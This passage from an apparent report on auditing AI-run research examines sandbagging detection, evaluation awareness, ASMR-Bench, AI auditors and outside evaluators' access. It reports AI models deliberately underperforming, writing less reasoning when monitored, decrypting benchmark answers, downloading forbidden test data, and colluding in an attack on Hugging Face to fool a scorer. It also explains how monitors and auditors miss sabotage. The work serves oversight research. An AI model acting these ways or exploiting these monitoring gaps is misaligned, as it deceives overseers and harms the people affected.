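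The comparison also detects only a drop in performance. If a new checkpoint does no better than the last one, it may be deliberately underperforming, or the extra training may not have helped.

### Signs of effort in the trace

A trace can show how much work went into a failure. Useful measures include the share of the GPU budget the agent used, how many settings it tried on each side of the comparison, and whether it investigated errors. The reviewer should compare these with the same agent's traces from similar tasks that went well.

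Low effort is common even when nobody suspects sandbagging. If the filter study's agent had stopped after 90 of its 320 GPU-hours, that would have been normal by the standard of the failed attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' reproduction test. The reviewer could ask the agent to continue and see whether the result improves. An improvement would show that the agent was able to do better, but it wouldn't help the reviewer tell laziness from deliberate underperformance.

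The length of an agent's written reasoning is becoming a poor measure of its effort. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them they were being monitored. A short trace may therefore mean that the agent made little effort, worked without writing out its steps, or wrote less because it had been told about a monitor.

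### Further training to draw out hidden ability

A small amount of training may bring out an ability that an agent has but isn't using. Researchers call this elicitation. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested it in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and the other had to identify those models.

The investigators first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity). They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was deliberately underperforming and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. They made these errors even though they had a weaker model, known to be honest, for comparison.

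In the next phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question brought every underperforming model up to its full ability. Demonstrations from other kinds of task didn't work. The investigators found the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models can also learn from demonstrations and sometimes improved too. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

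Training was therefore much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a company to make a particular decision. The company could train a copy of the filter study's agent on one well-run experiment, have the copy repeat the study, and use the new result without deciding whether the original agent failed on purpose. It would still need to decide that before trusting the original agent's other negative results.

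These findings may not carry over to research agents. The underperforming models all came from one base model, and the researchers had trained them to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to fix than one that developed its own reasons for holding back. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas good experiments can take many forms, and one demonstration may not be enough to teach a model to produce them.

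### When the agent recognises a test

A reference task measures normal performance only if the agent treats it as normal work, but current models often suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the team had expected.

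In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where test awareness shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction,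 both of which a reviewer needs to correct a score.

Two other experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test matter more than the fact that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

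peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. It fits OpenAI's finding, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as revealing that it was one. For reference tasks, this creates another innocent explanation for a low score: the agent may have guessed wrongly what the task was for and worked towards the wrong goal.

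An agent that recognises a test can also score higher because of it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public benchmark and decrypted its answers. Reference tasks should therefore be unpublished and look like the agent's usual work. Old internal experiments are a good source, as long as the agent can't find the original results.

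These precautions will sometimes fail, so a reviewer should treat good and bad scores differently. A good score shows that the agent can do the work, though it may have tried harder because it recognised the test. The reviewer still needs to explain a bad score. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. The recommendation follows a security incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people during an AISI test, often reasoning on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

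It can also be hard to tell why a model behaves well. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after that incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness caused the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What developers conclude about their own models

Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon is fairly reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google also concludes in its safety report that AI is not significantly accelerating AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved where AI has taken over parts of the work. As long as that is true, a person has some chance of noticing weak research. But Google acknowledges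 that Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and a model may behave better in a test than elsewhere if it detects that evaluators are reading its reasoning.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that existing measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms a little on many tasks. It also acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They explain that they worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could check the argument but had no separate data on how the models behaved.

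Hsu and Arnesen describe how OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between evaluations and real use. A company could check for sandbagging in a similar way by comparing an agent's success rate on reference tasks with its rate on ordinary tasks of similar difficulty, once people have established the right answers. Consistently worse results on the ordinary tasks would justify the same kind of inquiry as a score of four out of ten.

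## How much do reviewers catch, and does AI help?

In the most relevant test so far, people with two hours and AI help located a planted flaw in a machine learning project only about half the time. Complete records help a lot, at least for AI auditors, which can search far more of them than a person can read. But AI auditors raise many false alarms, and their reports are hard for people to check.

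### Two hours to find a flaw

ASMR-Bench, released in April 2026, comes closest to the job of reviewing an AI-run experiment. It uses nine existing machine learning projects, each with a paper and code. Each project has an honest version of the code that reproduces a key finding, and one or two sabotaged versions that lead to a different conclusion. The sabotage is always in the code, which can depart from the method described in the paper.

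Reviewers had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code, not counting breaks while experiments ran. They could use AI models and also received an audit written by GPT-5.2. They knew only that the code had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. Each reviewer gave a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed fixes. Three AI models also did the task on their own, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best.

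| Measure | People with AI help | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| First proposed fix was correct | 38% | 42% |
| One of the five fixes was correct | 54% | 53% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a reviewer distinguishes sabotaged projects from honest ones. It is the chance that the reviewer assigns a higher probability of sabotage to a randomly chosen sabotaged project than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.68, the reviewer would rate the honest project as more suspicious in about a third of such pairs.

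A reviewer who accepts more false alarms would catch more sabotaged projects. If the scores for honest and sabotaged projects form two bell curves of equal width, a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.77 would catch about 27% of sabotaged projects at a 5% false-alarm rate, or 58% at a 20% rate. For an AUROC of 0.68, those figures are 16% and 43%.

The human reviewers' AUROC may understate how good each of them was, because they used the probability scale differently. Suppose a suspicious reviewer gives an honest project a 60% chance of sabotage and a sabotaged one 80%, while a trusting reviewer gives 20% and 40%. Each reviewer ranks their own two projects correctly. But when their scores are pooled, the suspicious reviewer's honest project ranks above the trusting reviewer's sabotaged one, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. A company that compares scores from several reviewers should first find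 out how each of them uses the scale.

The reviewers said two hours wasn't long and they relied heavily on AI models to understand the code. Since all of them had this help, the results don't show how well people would do without it. They also don't show that AI alone is better than people with AI, because the two were about equally good at locating the flaw and there were only nine projects.

### False alarms and missing steps

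Real research code is full of bugs, odd habits and questionable choices that have nothing to do with sabotage. In ASMR-Bench, these made most reviewers too suspicious. The human reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave most projects a probability of sabotage above 50%. Gemini flagged nearly everything, often with more than 90% confidence, although its instructions asked for more moderate estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, tended to accept oddities too readily as reasonable decisions, and often stayed below 50% even when one of its proposed fixes was correct.

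Reviewers therefore often found it easier to spot something suspicious than to decide whether it was deliberate and whether it changed the result. Only the effect on the result can be tested directly. If a reviewer of the filter study finds a strange setting in the training script, they can do three filtered and three unfiltered runs with an ordinary setting, which would take 48 GPU-hours and show whether most of the two-point gain remains. But checking ten oddities this way would take 480 GPU-hours, more than the original study, so an auditor that flags everything isn't much help.

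Gemini nearly always included the right fix among its five when the flaw was a plain error in code or mathematics. Poor choices of settings, prompts or data were much harder, and for four of these flaws every type of auditor found the right fix less than 20% of the time. Some of these choices would look reasonable in any honest project.

The developers think omissions are the hardest flaws to catch. If nothing in a project mentions a choice that its result depends on, a reviewer has no suspicious line to notice. One remedy is for the reviewer to list the expected steps before opening the report, then look for each one and ask about any that has no record. For the filter study, the list might include tuning both sides of the comparison equally and searching the training text for copies of the test questions.

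ASMR-Bench may be harder than real audits in one way, because the person who planted the flaws could keep trying until one changed the result. Most ideas failed at first because the experiments were robust to small changes. If a protected registry recorded every run an agent made, a reviewer could find such failed attempts. The benchmark may be too easy in another way, because its projects reproduced published findings, while an agent doing original research may produce a result that reviewers can't compare with earlier work.

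### Ignoring the warning

People working alongside an agent seem to notice even less. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), an ICML study, more than 100 developers each worked with one of four AI models on a roughly five-hour software task. The models also tried to sabotage the work, for example by inserting malicious code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Their feedback suggests they missed it because they barely reviewed the code, the agent had a plausible cover story, and they trusted it too much.

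In one version of the experiment, a safety monitor warned the developers. This reduced the sabotage, but 56% still accepted the malicious code.

The task was ordinary software development, so neither percentage applies directly to machine learning experiments. The developers were also trying to build something, while the ASMR-Bench reviewers only had to look for flaws. That is a good reason to give the audit to someone who didn't commission the work and isn't waiting for it to finish. It is also a reason not to rely on warnings that people can ignore. If the filter study's training differs from what people approved, the system should hold the result until someone examines the difference and records a decision.

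### What traces and code add

Luo and colleagues measured how much records help an auditor. For each of the four failures they had studied in AI research systems, they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without. An AI classifier built on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project had the failure. Its accuracy was 51.4%, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74.0% when it also saw the traces and code.

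| Failure | Detected from the paper alone | Detected with traces and code | False alarms from the paper alone | False alarms with traces and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

The improvement was largest for leakage, which makes sense because the code shows which data the training used. For results chosen by test score, the classifier found twice as many cases but raised slightly more false alarms. It still missed a third of these cases, even though its instructions described the failure and what to look for.

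The paper gives p-values below one in ten million for all four improvements. The published accuracies imply much weaker evidence for two of them, with p-values of about 0.002 for easy benchmarks and 0.001 for choosing results by test score, although luck is still an unlikely explanation.

Some failures were so rare that the team had to add them by hand. To create leakage, for example, they changed the code and then edited the trace to match. The records in these projects therefore accurately described what had gone wrong, which might not be true if an agent were hiding something.

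All of these figures are for an AI reader. The experiment doesn't show whether a person given the same traces would do better, because they understand the research, or worse, because they would have to read thousands of lines in a limited time.

### Auditors that can search the whole project

The best results so far come from *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). The DiscoveryAgent research system carries out rounds of analysis and lets a scientist choose the next hypothesis between rounds. It saves a snapshot of the code, data and findings at each step. An "audit agent", which takes no part in the research, can search these snapshots, answer questions about them and rerun analyses.

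To test the audit agent, the team took 50 claims that DiscoveryAgent had made in a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The audit agent had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them. AI auditors did the same for two rival research systems, using whatever records those systems had kept.

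The team measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really were false) with recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the auditor, had an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims without reading them would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.268 means that the auditor left most of the false claims unflagged. This might be expected if the altered numbers looked plausible and the auditor had nothing to compare them with.

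Auditors did worse with the rival systems' records, even though the evidence was usually there. In one report, the share of stars with a certain measurement was changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary gave no figure and pointed to another file. Another report originally warned that the same data had been used both to select the model and to evaluate it. The altered version left out the warning, and all three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Missing information is evidently hard for AI auditors to notice too, and a complete record isn't enough if the reader has to piece it together.

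The near-perfect score covers only disagreements between a report and its records. If DiscoveryAgent had done a bad analysis but described it accurately, the claim would have counted as true. ASMR-Bench tested the harder task of judging whether the work itself was sound, which probably explains much of the difference in scores.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour to find errors that the team had inserted into a paper about an earlier project. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the audit agent and the full records.

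| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper describes this as 14 times as many errors, but that ratio rests on a single error found by the group without the audit agent. With four people in each group, a standard rank test can't give a p-value below 0.029, even if everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the records, since reviewers got both or neither. In the group with the agent, 19 of the 33 findings didn't match any inserted error, though some of these may have been real faults.

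Two incidents are at least as informative as the averages. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical error but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. In another case, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein-prediction task, against instructions, and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the snapshot from before that round, blocked the download and repeated the work from there. A reviewer of the filter study who found leakage could do the same and keep the runs from before the leakage.

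### Thirteen hundred transcripts in six days

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a review in which the records were far too long to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a hacking benchmark found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as part of an attempt to fool the benchmark's scorer. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done.

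The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The Semafor article *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. Even at a million tokens each, they would take one person about 32 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

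The investigators had three doubts about those pages. The simplest was that the analysis agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while, and they expect that others remain.

The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, since the attacker had approval from the message board, which consisted of the other agents in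 the attack.

Finally, the investigators doubted whether GPT-5.6 Sol was being honest with them. It had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, so they were relying on a model that had recently cooperated in the misconduct. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Albergotti.

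METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and that nobody could have done the job in six days without AI. Where they could, the investigators checked their work against something other than an AI agent's summary. To check whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. They also tested their method for estimating when each action took place against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions.

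The same approach would work for the filter study. A reviewer could pick a few scores at random from the evaluation service and check that each appears in the AI auditor's account. If several don't, the auditor has missed part of the project.

### Good for counting, less good for catching

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging cases were partly artificial, because researchers typically made them by telling a model to sabotage its task, then editing those instructions out of its reasoning.

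These are good results, but a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false flags when sandbagging is rare. Suppose a company audits 10,000 traces and 2% of them contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 160 of the 200 real cases but also flag 490 innocent traces, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. The 40 cases it missed would be among more than 9,000 unflagged traces.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where a company must catch almost every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is. The estimate works even though most of the flags are wrong:

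share of bad traces = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here 650 of the 10,000 traces were flagged, so the formula gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate on this company's traces is 6% instead of 5%, the estimate of bad traces falls to 0.7%. The company therefore needs people to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traces rather than take it from a published test.

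Some models also refuse to audit. Fable 5 and Opus 5 would not label the transcripts, and safety filters hindered METR's analysis until OpenAI provided a version of the model without them. Reviewers need to know when an AI auditor has refused to read a trace, or they may mistake the refusal for a clean result.

### What a review packet should put first

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a review packet, the set of documents a reviewer receives at the start of an audit, should not open with an AI auditor's summary and average scores for the agent's honesty and care. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor examined five models, three of which researchers had trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. The auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three. A human researcher then read the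 individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour and, within two hours, classified all five models correctly.

The AI auditor's notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage, but that information was lost when it combined thousands of them. Averaging scores inevitably hides rare sabotage in this way. If 10 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The experiment made averages look especially bad because even the honest models behaved erratically, and the saboteurs would have stood out against an ordinary Claude model. But agents that run real experiments also make plenty of harmless mistakes.

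None of these studies compared review packets, so the order below is a judgement based on what their reviewers missed. The examples combine faults that the filter study might have had.

| Order | Item | Example from the filter study | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim and the decision that depends on it | A gain of 2.0 points, and whether to use the filter in the next model | The reviewer can ignore oddities that affect neither |
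| 2 | Differences between what people approved and what ran | Run 23 trained for 2,000 extra steps | A program can find these without an AI's opinion |
| 3 | Totals from systems the agent can't edit | 40 registered runs, but enough GPU-hours for 50 | They can reveal work that the report leaves out |
| 4 | Expected steps with no record | No search for test questions in the training text | Omissions are the hardest flaws to notice |
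| 5 | The most worrying passages in the trace | The agent reads five test scores, then sets the threshold | Single cases disappear in an average |
| 6 | The AI auditor's summary | Its overall view, with a list of what it didn't read | It may be wrong, and it can influence everything the reviewer reads afterwards |

Each item should link directly to the original log entry or file, with enough surrounding text to understand it. It also makes sense to ask reviewers for a provisional verdict before they open the AI's summary. If they change their minds afterwards, they can record which evidence persuaded them.

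### Flagged cases and random cases

A reviewer who reads only what the AI has flagged will never find out what it misses. Some of the reading time therefore has to go to traces chosen at random. Suppose a team can read 50 traces a week, about the number that reach a person at Anthropic. A reasonable starting point would be:

- 35 flagged traces, beginning with those where a mistake would do the most harm
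- 5 drawn at random from the remaining flagged traces
- 10 drawn at random from the traces that the AI didn't flag

Reading the five lower-priority flags tests whether the ranking is any good. Reading the ten unflagged traces shows how much the auditor misses, but this takes time. If 1% of unflagged traces contained a serious problem, a sample of ten would have only about a 10% chance of including one. After a year the team would have read 520 and would have an over 99% chance of having found at least one.

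If all 520 sampled traces were clean, the true share of bad traces would probably be below 0.6%. In a million unflagged traces, that could still mean almost 6,000 bad ones. Reading traces at random works well for finding common failures in the auditor but poorly for finding rare ones. The team can improve its chances by sampling more from work where a failure would matter most, such as changes to training data or graders.

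A single study like the filter experiment needs a different split of the reviewer's time. With only 40 runs, a program can compare every run with the approved specification and the scheduler's records. The reviewer can then spend most of their time on what the program finds, and read two or three ordinary runs, chosen at random, from start to finish. Those runs also help the reviewer judge oddities, because a strange setting that appears in every run on both sides of the comparison is less likely to explain the gain.

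### Testing reviewers with known errors

A company can measure how much its own reviewers catch by giving them studies with errors that someone has planted. The method that Queen and colleagues used is easy to adapt:

1. Take completed studies that people have already checked thoroughly, and make copies outside the real registry so that nobody acts on them.
2. Plant errors of several kinds in some of the copies, including wrong numbers, poor choices of settings and missing steps. Leave the other copies unchanged.
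3. Give the copies to reviewers with the usual packet and time limit, without saying which contain errors.
4. Record the errors they find, the false alarms they raise and the time they take.
5. Repeat the test with different packets, or with and without the AI auditor, to see which arrangement works best.

The unchanged copies are essential because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted error, and only the objections to unchanged copies would show that the reviewer is indiscriminate. Someone also has to examine findings that don't match a planted error, since the original study may have had faults that the earlier check missed.

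Small tests give only rough estimates of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. A company will usually learn more by pooling the results of several reviewers than by ranking individuals. It should also keep errors rare in at least some tests, because reviewers in ordinary work may see dozens of sound studies in a row and have less reason to stay suspicious than in ASMR-Bench, where half the cases are bad.

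AI auditors should take the same tests, and retake them whenever the company changes the model or its instructions. Agents often recognise when they are being evaluated, so an AI auditor may recognise an invented error as a test. Real mistakes from past studies are therefore better test material.

### Blind spots and unread logs

The main objection to AI auditors is grader capture, the risk that they miss the same things as the agents they audit. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of errors. Only 4% of errors get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do if they miss exactly the same errors. In that case, the second auditor catches nothing new and creates false confidence.

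The evidence suggests that shared blind spots are a real but partial problem. The METR investigators' second analysis agent made the first one's mistake worse, which is consistent with the two sharing a blind spot. In ASMR-Bench, the best AI auditor suggested five fixes for each flaw, and for more than a quarter of the flaws planted by Claude Opus 4.6, none of the five was right. But its first fix was right for 68% of those flaws, compared with 42% of the flaws planted by a person. Hall and Thompson haven't yet tested whether models are more lenient towards other models from the same company.

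An AI auditor may share some blind spots with the model it audits, even if they come from different model families. Models also sometimes don't mention their shortcuts in the reasoning that the auditor reads. Reviewers therefore need checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as counting jobs.

The objection isn't decisive, because people can't read every trace themselves and most would go unread without AI auditors. Even an auditor that misses a fifth of the sandbagging finds far more than a team that reads one trace in 2,000. The practical risk is that a company treats a lack of flags as proof that nothing is wrong and stops paying people to read traces at random. For an important decision, such as whether the filter goes into the next model, a person should open the original records behind the claim even if the AI auditor has flagged nothing.

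## Who outside the project can inspect the records?

A reviewer can match jobs to registry entries or search a trace only if the company lets them see those records. Outsiders mostly saw finished models and published reports until late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outside evaluators work with internal records. The companies still control much of what those teams can publish, and the law requires developers to keep far fewer records than an audit would need.

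### Three kinds of reviewer

The people closest to the filter study can open every file and already know which odd settings are justified, but they also want a filter that works.

An independent group in the same company can have nearly the same access as the project team without sharing its stake in the result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared with two reviews, one by other Anthropic researchers and one by METR. Internal reviewers still work for the company whose decision they are examining.

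Reviewers outside the project have the least to lose from an unwelcome finding. METR, for example, relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it depends on developers for access to models and for the computing credits to run them, so a company that disliked a report could decline another assessment.

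| Reviewer | What they can usually see | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| The project team | Everything, including conversations that nobody recorded | The manager waiting for the result |
| An independent internal group | Most records, if executives give it the authority | The same executives |
| Outsiders | Whatever their agreement with the company covers | Their own organisation, its funders and the public |

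An outside evaluator's findings depend heavily on who chooses the evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is enough to test an argument, but an evaluator who audited the filter study this way could ask how the agent had averaged its scores and still have no reason to ask about ten runs that nobody had mentioned.

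Later exercises gave outsiders more access. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face attack then read OpenAI's transcripts on the company's premises, over three visits and without pay.

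### What the final checkpoint leaves out

Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms, and testers cannot learn either from the weights. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

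OpenAI has given outside testers early model checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This helps because the developer can still act on what the testers find. But a tester who has only one checkpoint learns little about the data and graders used to train it.

Suppose run 23 saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and the agent slipped test questions into the training data between steps 9,000 and 9,500. A reviewer who tests only the final checkpoint gets one accuracy score, 63.0%. Testing all ten checkpoints might show that accuracy jumped between steps 8,000 and 10,000, and the reviewer would then know which part of the data log to read.

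Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

1. Training did not reward it for subverting its developers.
2. Demanding tests find no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried during internal use.
4. Its reasoning would have given it away if it had.

A reviewer can test only the second mainly on a finished model. The first requires the training data and the graders, the third requires logs of internal use, and the fourth requires both the reasoning and the monitors that are supposed to read it.

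### METR's proposal for unreleased models

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed a way for developers to produce and share evidence about the AI they use internally. The first of the proposal's three parts covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. The second covers whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

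The question about suppressed evidence is the most relevant to an audit of training, and transcripts alone are not enough to answer it. In Google's small run with the misapplied penalty, the model mentioned cheating less while showing more signs of it. An evaluator who had only the late transcripts would have seen an improvement. To find the suppression, they would need transcripts from several stages of training, and preferably the checkpoints too, so they could ask each one new questions.

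An evaluator also needs enough computing capacity to run the checkpoints. If one evaluation takes six minutes on one GPU, testing ten checkpoints from each of the filter study's 40 runs would take 40 GPU-hours, an eighth of the 320 GPU-hours that the runs themselves needed. Testing only those from runs 17 and 23 would take two GPU-hours. Large models need far more compute, and having AI agents read the transcripts takes compute too. A company could therefore formally grant generous access and still limit an investigation by providing too few GPUs.

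### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", with the aim of helping evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. The team's six members have access to internal tools close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company can't veto their conclusions, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, sensibly cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

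On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which give each assessor the access that OpenAI considers necessary for a particular assessment. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Assessor | Scope and access | Publication |
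|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing Apollo's four claims with selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, and flagged behaviour | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
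| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using sampled checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. That seems right, because METR can set its own priorities only within one selected run. It could examine that run thoroughly and still miss a problem in a smaller one. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which may be useful to the company, but the public may not learn much from it.

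Good records give outsiders some independence that a contract doesn't. An unusual condition in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that, for a week, a grader could see a model's reasoning. Apollo could establish this itself from a saved copy of the grader's inputs. Without that copy, it would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact.

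### What withheld evidence does to a conclusion

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how redaction can mislead readers even when the published conclusion is reasonable. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

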